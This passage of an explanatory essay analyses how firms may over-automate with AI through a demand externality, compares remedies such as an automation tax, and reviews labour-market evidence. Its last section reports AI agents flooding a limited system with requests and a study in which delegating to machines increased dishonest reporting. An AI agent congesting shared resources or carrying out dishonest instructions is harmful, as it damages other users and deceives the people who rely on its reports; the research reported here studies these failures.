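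Like the senders of holiday cards, these agents could escape the worse outcome if enough of them switched together. But the experiment gave them no reason to care about the outcome. An agent might behave differently if following the majority lost money for its principal.

### When agreement helps

Following the majority helps when an option becomes more useful as more agents choose it, as with a word, a file format or a side of the road. It does harm when each additional agent makes the option less useful, as with a place in a crowded bar. In a search for the best applicant, agreement loses the chance that somebody else would have noticed what the shared ranking missed.

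A convention may be useful but still worse than an alternative. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient design because it is already common in the code. Copying may be sensible for each agent because consistency makes the code easier to maintain, but then no agent tries the better design.

Agents can also agree on a rule that makes them choose differently. The 100 agents that share 70 places could form ten groups of ten and take turns, with three groups sitting out each round. Each agent would get a place in seven rounds out of ten, and all 70 places would be filled without overload. Independent draws with probability 0.6 fill only about 60 places on average. If one extra agent spoils the resource for everybody, as at El Farol, nobody gains by going out of turn, so the rule needs no enforcement. If an extra agent only slows the service slightly, an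 agent does gain by going out of turn, just as each herder in Hardin's pasture gains by adding an animal.

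## Why firms may automate more than suits them all

Most of the experiments described so far were about choices made by AI agents. This section is about firms deciding how much of their work to automate with AI. Each firm's micromotive is its own profit.

A firm that replaces some of its workers with AI saves their wages and loses hardly any sales, because its own workers buy only a small part of what it sells. But if all firms do this, many of their customers lose income at the same time. Concluding that all firms must gain from automating together because each gains from automating alone is a *fallacy of composition*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part is also true of the whole. Similarly, a hockey player who takes off his helmet to gain an advantage loses that advantage if all the other players do the same.

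*Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* (Ganz, 2026) traces this idea to Karl Marx, who thought that competition forces firms into choices that are rational for each of them but undermine the conditions they all depend on. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) turns it into a mathematical model of one industry. The model is about a *demand externality*, the sales other firms lose when one firm's layoffs reduce what workers can spend. According to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*, Tsoukalas claims only that this mechanism deserves attention, not that AI will inevitably crash the economy.

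### What one layoff saves and costs

In the model, several identical firms start with the same number of jobs, each consisting of one task. The firms decide at the same time what share of their tasks to give to AI. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's products. When they lose their jobs, new work or benefits replace only part of their wages. In the basic version, the owners spend nothing on these products.

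The values below come from one of the paper's illustrations, with the wage set at 1. They are not estimates for a real industry.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Wage per task | 1 |
| *c* | Cost of AI per task | 0.3 |
| *s* = *w* − *c* | What a firm saves per automated task | 0.7 |
| *λ* | Share of income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| *η* | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.3 |
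| *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* | Sales the industry loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| *N* | Number of firms | 7 |
| *k* | How quickly integration costs rise | 1 |

A worker who loses a wage of 1 gets 0.3 of it back and is 0.7 poorer. Half of that 0.7 would have gone to this industry, so its sales fall by 0.35. The seven firms sell equal amounts at the same price, so each loses a seventh of the 0.35, or 0.05. The firm that automated the task saves 0.7 and loses 0.05 in sales, while its six rivals together lose 0.30.

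### How far firms automate

Some tasks are harder to give to AI than others. Firms start with the easiest, and once a firm has automated a share *α* of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs *kα*. The next task therefore adds

*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα*

to the firm's profit. The firm keeps automating until this reaches zero, which happens at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss of sales, *ℓ*, instead of *ℓ*/*N*. They would stop at

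*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the gap between what firms do and what would suit them all:

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

These formulas apply as long as both rates lie between 0 and 1. With the values above, each firm automates (0.7 − 0.05)/1 = 65% of its tasks, although 35% would maximise joint profit. When a firm automates the last of these tasks, it saves 0.7, pays 0.65 for integration and loses 0.05 in sales, so it gains nothing, while its rivals together lose 0.30.

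If every firm automates a share *α* of its jobs, each gains (*s* − *ℓ*)*α* − *kα*²/2 per original job, compared with no automation. This gain is about 0.061 at 35% and about 0.016 at 65%. If the wage of 1 stands for $100,000, the gain falls from $6,125 to $1,625 per job. Firms are still slightly better off at 65% than if AI had never appeared, but they gain almost three-quarters less than they would have at 35%.

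Workers lose too. Their average income per original job, including whatever replaces lost wages, is 1 with no automation, 0.755 when firms automate 35% of tasks, and 0.545 when they automate 65%. Moving from 65% to 35% would therefore benefit both owners and workers, but workers would still be better off with no automation. The first automated task raises the owners' total profit by 0.35 and lowers a worker's income by 0.7. With these numbers, somebody who valued a dollar of workers' income at least half as much as a dollar of profit would want no automation.

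This comparison counts profits and workers' incomes but leaves out a benefit to buyers. In the basic model, the industry always makes and sells the same quantity, so when spending falls, the price falls too, and people whose incomes have not changed get more for their money.

### Why foresight and promises do not help

The table shows what one firm gains per original job if it automates either 35% or 65% of its tasks, depending on what the other six firms do.

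| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| **This firm automates 65%** | 0.106 | 0.016 |

The firm gains 0.045 by automating 65%, whatever the others do. Their layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whether or not it lays off its own workers, so they don't affect which choice is better. Automating 65% is a dominant strategy, so the firm doesn't need to predict what its rivals will do, unlike a customer deciding whether to go to the El Farol bar.

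For the same reason, the problem would remain even if every manager understood the model perfectly. A manager who foresees a collapse in sales can't prevent it by holding back alone. If the other six firms were at 65%, a firm that stopped at 35% would end up worse off than if nobody had automated anything. Unlike the senders of holiday cards, the firms can't solve the problem by talking, because each would benefit from breaking an agreement even if it were certain that the others would keep it.

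Some agreements can still help while they last. Suppose four of the seven firms choose the rate that maximises their combined profit. They bear four-sevenths of the damage they do, so they automate 50% of their tasks. Each member gains 0.028 instead of 0.016, but the three firms outside the pact gain 0.046 without doing anything. A member that went back to 65% while the other three kept their promise would gain 0.039, so the pact is as hard to keep as the one among the fishing boats.

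Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give other reasons to doubt that all the firms would form a lasting pact. Rivals can't easily see how much work a firm has automated. If they find out that a firm has broken its promise, they may be unable to undo the damage, because automation often requires large investments that a firm can't get back. Cheating also becomes harder to detect and punish when there are many firms.

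These are good reasons, but the evidence on people leaves more room for success than the model does. Ostrom's participants showed more restraint once they could talk. A few firms that meet repeatedly and can check one another's payrolls might manage some restraint too. The model's result doesn't exclude this, because it applies to a single decision by firms that care only about profit.

### When it becomes a prisoner's dilemma

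Individual and joint interest conflict most sharply when integrating AI costs nothing (*k* = 0). Every task is then equally worth automating, so each firm automates either all of them or none. Automating everything is a dominant strategy if *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, but if all firms do it, they all earn less when *s* is less than *ℓ*. Between these two values of *s*, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma like the one with the hockey helmets.

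Suppose AI costs 0.8 per task, which saves a firm 0.2. Automating a task also loses the firm 0.05 in sales, so it gains 0.15 whatever the others do. But once all seven firms have automated everything, each has saved 0.2 per task and lost 0.35 in sales, leaving it 0.15 per task worse off than if none had automated.

This dilemma would not arise if AI had its original cost of 0.3. The saving of 0.7 would exceed the lost sales of 0.35, so full automation would give the firms their highest joint profit. For the values of *λ* and *η* used here, the pure prisoner's dilemma requires AI to cost more than 65% of the wage. The most dramatic version of the argument therefore applies to AI that is only moderately cheaper than people. The pure dilemma can never occur if AI is free, because workers can't cut their spending by more than the wages they have lost.

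The gap can close even when integration has some cost. If *k* were 0.35 or less instead of 1, full automation would also be the joint optimum in the example. Workers would then have 30% of their former income, but automating less would no longer raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against treating this as harmless, because the gains still have to be shared. They recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

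### More competitors and better AI

Competition widens the gap because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. The table uses the original values and changes only the number of firms.

| Firms | Share of tasks they automate | Profit gain per original job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.046 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.016 |
| 100 | 70% | 0.001 |

As the number of firms grows, automation approaches 70%, twice the rate that would maximise their joint profit, and the gain from automation disappears, as profit did in Gordon's fishery. In both cases only separate decision-makers count, so a firm that replaces a thousand workers with a thousand AI agents still counts as one decision-maker.

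A monopolist has no gap because it has no rivals to bear part of the loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas contrast this with work by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in which even a single firm would automate too much because firms ignore the hardship of laid-off workers who can't borrow while they look for new jobs. A merger would reduce the demand externality, but that is a weak argument for monopolies because the basic model fixes how much each firm produces and therefore leaves out the usual complaint that a monopolist produces less in order to charge more.

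A firm with very few competitors may not automate at all. Suppose integration is free, workers spend all their income on the industry's products, and AI again costs 0.8. Each automated task then saves 0.2 and reduces the industry's sales by 0.7. With three firms, each bears 0.23 of that loss, so none of them automates. With four, each bears only 0.175, so they all automate, and each ends up 0.5 worse off per task. A fourth firm might therefore stay out, because its entry would trigger the layoffs that made entry unprofitable. The three existing firms would keep their profits and their workers, but customers would have less choice.

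Cheaper AI and more productive AI have different effects. If the cost of AI in the main example fell from 0.3 to 0.1, firms would automate 85% of tasks, while the share that would be best for them jointly would be 55%. Both shares would be 20 percentage points higher than before, so the gap between them would remain 30 points.

More productive AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would suit them all. If AI produces more per task than a person does, a firm that automates more than its rivals has more to sell and takes some of their customers, so every firm has an extra reason to automate. When they all do it, their market shares stay the same, and the additional output only lowers the price because customers have no more money to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that people can then buy more with each dollar, so the wider gap does not prove that more productive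 AI makes people worse off overall.

Falling wages would reduce automation, but they are a poor solution. If the wage fell from 1 to 0.6, AI would save firms less and each layoff would destroy less demand. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 18. Firms would stop automating only once the wage had fallen to about 0.32, barely more than the cost of AI, so workers would keep their jobs but lose more than two-thirds of their pay.

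### Six possible remedies

In a LinkedIn post quoted by NDTV, Tsoukalas complained that the debate concentrates on what happens after automation. He and Hemenway Falk compare six policies by whether each changes a firm's reasons for automating another task. The table applies their formulas to the main example.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| **No policy** | 65% | 35% |
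| **Retraining that raises *η* from 0.3 to 0.6** | 67% | 50% |
| **Universal basic income** | 65% | 35% |
| **Tax on profits** | 65% | 35% |
| **Workers receive half of all profits** | 64% | 35% |
| **Pact among four of the seven firms** | 50% in the pact, 65% outside | 35% |
| **Tax of 0.30 per automated task** | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income pays everybody the same amount, whether or not they have lost their job. It raises every firm's sales equally whether the firm automates 35% of its tasks or 65%, so it does not change how much the firm chooses to automate. It could make over-automation worse over time, because higher sales may attract more firms to the industry. But payments that go only to people who have lost their jobs replace lost wages, which reduces the damage from each layoff.

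A tax on profits also leaves a firm's choice unchanged. If the government takes a fifth of the firm's profit, the option that earned the most before tax still earns the most after it. The result could change if the government used the money to replace laid-off workers' wages, but the change would come from the payments, which the government could fund in other ways.

Giving workers a share of profits affects how much firms automate, because workers spend part of that share on the industry's products. When a firm's automation reduces demand, it also reduces profits, and so reduces what workers spend from them. But this effect is weak, and firms in the example would still automate 61% of their tasks even if workers received all the profits. Workers spend only half of their income in this industry, so firms would have to pay out 200% of their profits to close the gap.

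Firms would not share profits voluntarily either. For every dollar a firm gave its workers, they would spend 50 cents on the industry's products. The firm would get back a seventh of that, about 7 cents, and its rivals would get the other 43 cents. Profit sharing is therefore another prisoner's dilemma, which would prevent firms from adopting even this partial solution to the first.

Better retraining shrinks the gap mainly by making automation less harmful. In the table, firms automate slightly more when retraining improves, but the level that would be best for them jointly rises much further, from 35% to 50%, because people who find good jobs keep spending. Retraining closes the gap only if it replaces laid-off workers' entire wages, because automation then destroys no demand.

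A firm and its workers could agree on severance pay, which also replaces part of the lost wages. But bargaining between them can't deal with most of the externality, because the rest of the loss falls on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in these negotiations. Those owners would have to bargain with the firm themselves, and any pact they reached would have the weaknesses described above.

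### A tax on each automated task

A Pigouvian tax makes each firm pay for the sales it takes from its rivals. In the example, the tax is 0.30 per automated task, or *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) in general. Automating the next task then adds 0.7 − 0.30 − 0.05 − *α* to the firm's profit. This gain falls to zero at an automation rate of 35%, so each firm, still deciding for itself, stops at the rate that suits them all.

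As with the fishing fee and the road toll, whether firms gain from the tax depends on what happens to the money. Each firm pays 0.30 on 35% of its tasks, or 0.105 per original job. If the government kept all of it, a firm would be 0.044 worse off than if nobody had automated, whereas with no tax it was 0.016 better off. If the government returned the money in equal payments that did not depend on how much each firm automated, every firm would gain the full 0.061.

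The government could instead return 0.060 per job to the firms, which would leave them as well off as before the tax, and spend the other 0.045 on displaced workers. If it used that money for effective retraining, the tax could fall over time. With *η* at 0.6, for example, the right tax would be 0.17 instead of 0.30.

To set the tax, a government needs to know how much demand a typical layoff destroys and how much each firm has automated. Measuring automation is difficult, although the government can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals never see. The tax doesn't have to be exact, because the lost profit is proportional to the square of the excess automation. A tax of 0.15, half the correct amount, would halve the excess and recover three-quarters of the lost profit if the government returned the revenue to firms. A larger difficulty is that firms might move their automated work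 to countries without the tax.

Of the six policies, only this tax closes the gap, but other measures could also close it in the same model. A law limiting every firm to automating 35% of its tasks would have the same effect, just as a league rule solves the helmet problem. The firms in the model are identical, so one limit suits them all. In a real industry, firms differ, and a tax would let those with the most to gain from AI automate more than the others. The case for either measure depends on the lost spending not returning some other way, such as through lower interest rates.

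### When laid-off workers end up earning more

The externality can also be positive. Suppose people who lose their jobs move into ones that pay 20% more, so that *η* is 1.2. Each automated task then increases the industry's sales by 0.10. The firm gets only a seventh of that increase and its rivals get the rest, so it automates too little. In the example, firms would automate 71% of their tasks when 80% would maximise joint profit. A subsidy would correct this, and more competition would widen the gap.

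Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is possible, since building data centres and power plants creates skilled jobs. But they consider it less likely in the near future, because workers displaced in the past often had large, lasting income losses. Their case for a tax therefore depends on an assumption about what happens to people after a layoff that can't be verified from the model alone.

### Automation and the risk of revolt

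Firms may also harm one another by automating, because automation can make political unrest more likely. In the model in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026), automation raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and greater inequality makes a successful workers' revolt more likely. When firms decide separately, they automate more than owners as a group would like, so a government that represents the owners would want to limit automation even if it cared nothing for workers.

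Such a government can redistribute income to workers or suppress political action instead of limiting automation. Either option lets firms automate more without increasing the danger to owners. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the government prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital. Owners can therefore solve their collective problem at the workers' expense, much as Schelling's racketeers solved theirs by enforcing a code of silence.

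## Objections to the automation argument and the evidence so far

The argument that automating firms destroy one another's demand works only if much of the income workers lose never returns to those firms as sales. Many economists doubt this, because the money a firm saves on wages goes to somebody who will spend or invest it. Several made this point in February 2026 in response to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay by the investment research firm Citrini Research.

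The essay is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs, in a spiral that Citrini said had "no natural brake". Lichtenberg reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) that unemployment in this scenario reaches 10.2%, American shares fall 38%, and people who once had high salaries default on their mortgages.

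Some software and finance shares fell after the essay appeared. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics blogger Noah Smith suspected that traders had panicked, since the essay told a story and contained no news. He also complained that Citrini had no explicit model of the economy, so readers couldn't tell why the economy in its story crashed. Smith could think of two ways an AI boom might cause a crash, but considered neither very likely and thought governments would know how to respond.

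### Lost wages are somebody's income

The economist Brian Albrecht gave a fuller answer in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026). Every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income for someone. If workers' share of national income fell from 56% to 46%, as in Citrini's scenario, capital owners would receive those ten percentage points. They would spend some of that income and save the rest, and their savings would finance investment, for example in data centres.

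Albrecht also argued that Citrini overlooked how falling prices would limit the harm from automation. When AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it or have money left over for something else. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and ended up employing more tellers.

People would still have useful work to do even if AI were better at everything. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at caring for patients. To provide as much care as a person does in an hour, AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person providing the same care gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense to leave the care to people. That work might not pay well, though, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall.

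His point about income doesn't rule out a slump either, because output equals income in a recession too. If people spend less and firms respond by producing less, output and income fall together. Whether that happens depends on whether the people who gain income spend or invest as much of it as the workers would have. Suppose $100 moves from workers, who would have spent $90 of it, to owners, who spend $40. Total demand stays the same only if investment rises by $50.

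Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, also published a reply. According to Lichtenberg, it argued that Citrini's scenario requires workers' income to collapse and owners to spend nothing. That overstates what the scenario requires, since demand can fall if owners spend less than workers and investment doesn't make up the difference. Citadel's stronger argument was that replacing office workers on a large scale would require far more computing power. If this made computing more expensive than human labour for some tasks, firms would stop automating them.

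Citadel Securities also cited data from early 2026 showing that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and that the share of people using generative AI at work every day was stable. These figures are evidence that mass displacement had not begun, but they can't show what would happen to demand if it did.

### Why the money might not come back

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas respond to this kind of objection in an appendix to *The AI Layoff Trap*. They argue that wealthy owners already have the everyday things they need, so they put extra income into luxuries, savings and other assets. A firm that sells cheap furniture can't easily switch to these customers, because its factories, brand, shops and trained staff are suited to cheap furniture. By the time it could sell to the rich, it might have lost years of savings from automation to its rivals.

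Even if owners spent like workers, firms in the previous section's example would still automate too much. Owners' spending would then have the same effect as giving workers all the profits, which barely reduces automation.

But the model leaves out spending by the people who supply the AI. When a firm in the example automates its last task, it pays 0.30 for the AI and 0.65 to integrate it, almost as much as the wage of 1 that it saves. In the model, none of this money returns to the industry, although the engineers and electricians who earn it presumably spend some of it on furniture.

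The argument about luxuries also shows only that the makers of everyday goods would lose sales. If the same money went to boatbuilders, total demand would not fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept a version of this objection that concerns interest rates. When income shifts to people who save more, interest rates should fall until businesses and other borrowers want to spend the extra savings. Demand then moves from some firms to others, and there is no case for their automation tax.

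They reply that lower interest rates may be unable to maintain total demand. A central bank can't cut rates much once they are near zero, and a person who has just lost a job may be unable to borrow at any rate. The first condition could cause a lasting shortage of demand. The second supports their argument less, because lower rates could still raise investment enough to maintain total demand, even if they did little for the person who can't get a loan. They describe this as an argument that their result is robust, since their model has no interest rate.

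### A slump or a boom

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, do include interest rates and find that the outcome depends on policy. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save more of their income as they get richer. Better AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do, and firms always automate these tasks because it is cheaper. As in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each firm ignores the sales that others lose when workers earn less.

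Suppose the economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40, and the central bank keeps the interest rate (after inflation) fixed. Workers spend all of their 60, so everything is sold only if owners consume and invest a total of 40. At that interest rate, owners spend exactly what they earn only when they earn 40. If AI raises their share of income from 40% to 43%, output has to fall to about 93, because 43% of 93 is 40. Workers' income drops from 60 to 53, even though the economy could now produce more.

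Firms that automate may also sell less. With these numbers, a firm whose costs fall by 5% when it automates sells about 2% less than before. If its costs fall by 10%, it sells about 3% more, because the lower price outweighs the weaker demand.

If the central bank instead adjusts interest rates to maintain full employment, the same technology causes a boom. Output eventually rises by about 10% in the simulation. Workers' consumption falls at first, because their share of income shrinks before the gains in productivity arrive, but later rises above its original level. The researchers stress that they are not predicting a slump and that the numbers are illustrative.

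Maintaining full employment requires a burst of inflation at the start of the boom. Automation reduces firms' demand for workers, so wages have to fall relative to prices if everybody is to keep a job. Employers rarely cut dollar wages, so prices rise instead. A central bank that refused to tolerate this inflation would have to accept higher unemployment in the early years.

The second danger comes later. Heavy investment supports demand while firms are automating, but when it slows, the central bank has to cut interest rates to make up for weak consumption. In one simulation, rates reach zero and the economy gets stuck with unemployment and low investment. Rates in that simulation started at only about 0.5%, so there was little room to cut them.

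### Subsidise jobs or tax automation?

Fornaro and Wolf recommend supplementing monetary policy with employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. A subsidy limits inflation by making workers cheaper for firms, and supports demand by raising workers' income. In their model, a tax on owners funds the subsidy. But if the economy is already at full employment, the extra consumption forces the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces investment.

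A subsidy for keeping jobs can have the same effect on a firm's decision as a tax on automation, although the subsidy costs the government money and the tax raises it. In the previous section's example, a subsidy of 0.30 for each job a firm keeps would reduce automation as much as the tax of 0.30 per automated task, because the firm would lose the subsidy when it automated the job. Fornaro and Wolf consider only subsidies too small to change which tasks firms automate, so theirs maintain demand without slowing automation.

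The better approach depends largely on whether the central bank can maintain full employment. If it can, letting firms automate and sharing the gains would be better than a tax that prevented automation, which would sacrifice much of the extra output. If interest rates are stuck at zero, the case for slowing automation is stronger, although government spending could also replace the missing demand. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* recommends ordinary monetary and fiscal policy if people don't spend the gains from higher productivity.

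### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

US employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 job cuts announced between January and November 2026, about 21% of the total. The German market report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) takes these figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off employees find new work. The count for the same months of 2025 was 54,694, according to *Американцы потеряли больше 200 тысяч рабочих мест из-за внедрения ИИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. The monthly numbers vary widely, with 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

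Until recently, mostly technology companies cited AI as a reason for layoffs. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) notes that insurers and makers of consumer products did so too in November. But announced layoffs have not necessarily happened yet, and a company may prefer to attribute them to AI rather than admit that its sales are weak.

Total announced job cuts fell by 41% to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of the decline came from government, where cuts fell by 92%, so the total is a poor guide to what private companies are doing with AI.

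A rough calculation suggests that these cuts could have had little effect on demand. Suppose all 142,393 people lost their jobs, each had earned $100,000, and new work or benefits replaced 30% of that income. If they reduced their spending by the full amount of lost income, total spending would fall by about $10 billion a year. That is less than 0.04% of the US economy, which Albrecht puts at $28 trillion, and far too little to detect in national statistics.

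### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI may affect hiring more than layoffs. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed jobs, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier.

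Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them. It was largest in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists people. Young workers may be more affected because AI can reproduce knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge people gain from experience.

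The researchers warn that these patterns don't prove AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

The economist David Deming suspects that remote work, rather than AI, explains the decline in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he points out that the decline started about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The same article describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap they measured remained after they accounted for remote work. The two findings could both be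 right, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied employment in particular jobs, not unemployment among graduates.

Recent graduates' prospects began to worsen relative to other workers' in early 2021. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI as late as September 2023. AI therefore can't have started the decline, though it could have made it worse since then. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

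### Are firms destroying one another's demand?

The demand externality requires displacement, but displacement doesn't prove it, because displaced workers may find other jobs and other people may spend more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to two signs of strain in early 2026. Business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to US economic growth in the first quarter, and the personal saving rate fell to 3.6% in March, the lowest since late 2022.

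Neither is good evidence for their mechanism. Albrecht would expect high investment if owners put their income to use, and consumer spending can contribute less to growth without falling. A low saving rate means households are spending more of their income. According to the paper's appendix, a shift of income towards owners should make people want to save more in total, although laid-off workers living off their savings would pull the rate down.

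So far, AI may have increased demand. The Economic Policy Institute estimated that spending on data centres and other AI-related investment added about 0.35 percentage points more than usual to growth in early 2025. Rising share prices also led people to spend more. This could reverse quickly, and the institute calculated that a $10 trillion fall in share prices would reduce consumer spending by about $200 billion. That reduction would come from the stock market, however, and could happen without any layoffs.

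The wider economy didn't look short of customers in late 2026 either. Inland News Today reports that unemployment was 4.1% in October and inflation had risen to 3.8%. In early December, economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which central banks do to restrain demand. Inflation would fit the early phase of the boom that Fornaro and Wolf describe, but it has many other possible causes.

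Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement hasn't reached the scale at which their mechanism would be visible. They suggest looking for falling profits together with mass layoffs, particularly in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where many competing firms are automating. There is little sign of this pattern so far. The Economic Policy Institute found that about two percentage points of corporate income shifted from profits to workers between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, whereas in the model both owners and workers lose.

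The proposed test is also weak because profits and jobs fall together in any ordinary recession, and competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers until little profit is left. These industries are a poor place to look for the effect, because people who work in customer support don't buy much customer support. If workers in the earlier example spent 2% of their income on their own industry's products instead of 50%, the excess automation would be about 1 percentage point instead of 30. Supermarkets, landlords and restaurants would bear most of the lost sales. The mechanism therefore matters only across a large part of the economy, and at that scale the objection about interest rates applies in full.

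A better test would measure local spending. Researchers could compare shop sales in towns where a large employer replaced many workers with AI against sales in similar towns. They would need to count people the employer would otherwise have hired among those replaced, since they too would have less to spend. Shops that use no AI would be especially informative, because their losses couldn't come from their own automation.

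Lower sales in those towns would show that layoffs harm other firms, but the money might have gone to boatbuilders or data centres elsewhere. To show that demand had disappeared, researchers would also need national data showing that workers' income and total spending fell while productivity rose, and that unemployment stayed high even after the central bank had cut interest rates as far as it could.

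## Features of AI agents that worsen or ease collective failures

Once managers automate work, the AI agents doing it also deal with one another, and they differ from people in ways that can worsen or ease the collective failures described earlier. Agents can act with little effort and their principals can copy them at will, which removes limits that kept some problems small. But agents can also negotiate with little effort, and they may be able to make promises that others can verify.

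### When acting costs almost nothing

In Gordon's fishery, the $10,000 cost of running a boat for a season kept the fleet from growing beyond 30. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. They think this will make markets more efficient in some ways but can also congest them.

The fishery shows how a lower cost can do harm. Each boat catches fish worth $40,000, minus $1,000 for every boat in the fishery. If a boat cost only $2,000 to run, more boats would join until there were about 38. The owners would break even, as they did with 30 boats, but the fleet would catch $76,000 worth of fish instead of $300,000. People who eat fish would lose most of their supply. A sole owner would benefit from the cheaper boats, because the highest possible profit would rise from $225,000 to $361,000.

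Job applications have a similar problem. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when AI makes it easy to write a customised cover letter, employers may receive a flood of applications and then find it harder to choose the right person. Suppose 100 people are looking for work, 100 employers have one job each, and each person has time to write to the five employers they like best. Each employer gets about five letters, all from people who particularly want the job. If agents write to every employer, each employer gets 100 letters and can't tell which applicants particularly want the job. An applicant who still wrote to only five employers would face 99 rivals for each job instead of about four, so she has to let her agent write to them all too.

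Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back a cost, for example by charging for each post. They say one such charge, Cloudflare's "pay-per-crawl", which lets website owners bill the operators of AI crawlers, follows the logic of a Pigouvian tax.

A small fee could be effective because agents' work is cheap but not free. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program for $20,000, or 20 cents a line. If an agent needs 10 cents' worth of computing power to send an application, a $1 fee makes the application 11 times as expensive. The same fee would matter little to a person who spends an hour on an application.

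### Speed and numbers

In the model of the shared data channel, surplus falls as the number of independent users grows, and agents make it easy to add users. Agents can also make requests faster than people can react. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

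Anthropic, the developer of Claude, suggests that a forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent this kind of failure. It says success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

Adding agents can cause trouble even when they share a goal. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build an online fantasy game from shared code in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. As the swarms grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the game, with a steep drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Many of those changes conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still completed most of its changes.

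Institutions react more slowly than agents. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, note that developers can change an AI system within days, while laws and habits take months or years to adapt. In their version of the restaurant problem, the restaurants' systems respond to unused reservations by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices because demand looks high.

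Speed could also help agents catch a cheat sooner. If breaking an agreement earns $1,000 a day and the others take 30 days to notice, the cheat makes $30,000. If they notice after an hour, it makes about $42. Fast agents are therefore most dangerous where nobody monitors them as fast as they act.

### Restraint that gets lost in delegation

People often restrain themselves more than the classic models predict. For example, participants in Ostrom's experiments kept promises that nobody enforced. Delegating to AI agents could remove this restraint, because principals may ask for things they wouldn't do themselves, and agents may do things that a human assistant would refuse.

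In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls in private. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them. They earned from 1 cent for a reported one up to 6 cents for a reported six.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| **Themselves** | 95% |
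| **By telling a machine what to report for each roll** | about 75% |
| **By choosing examples to train a machine** | about 50% |
| **By setting a machine's dial between accuracy and profit** | about 15% |

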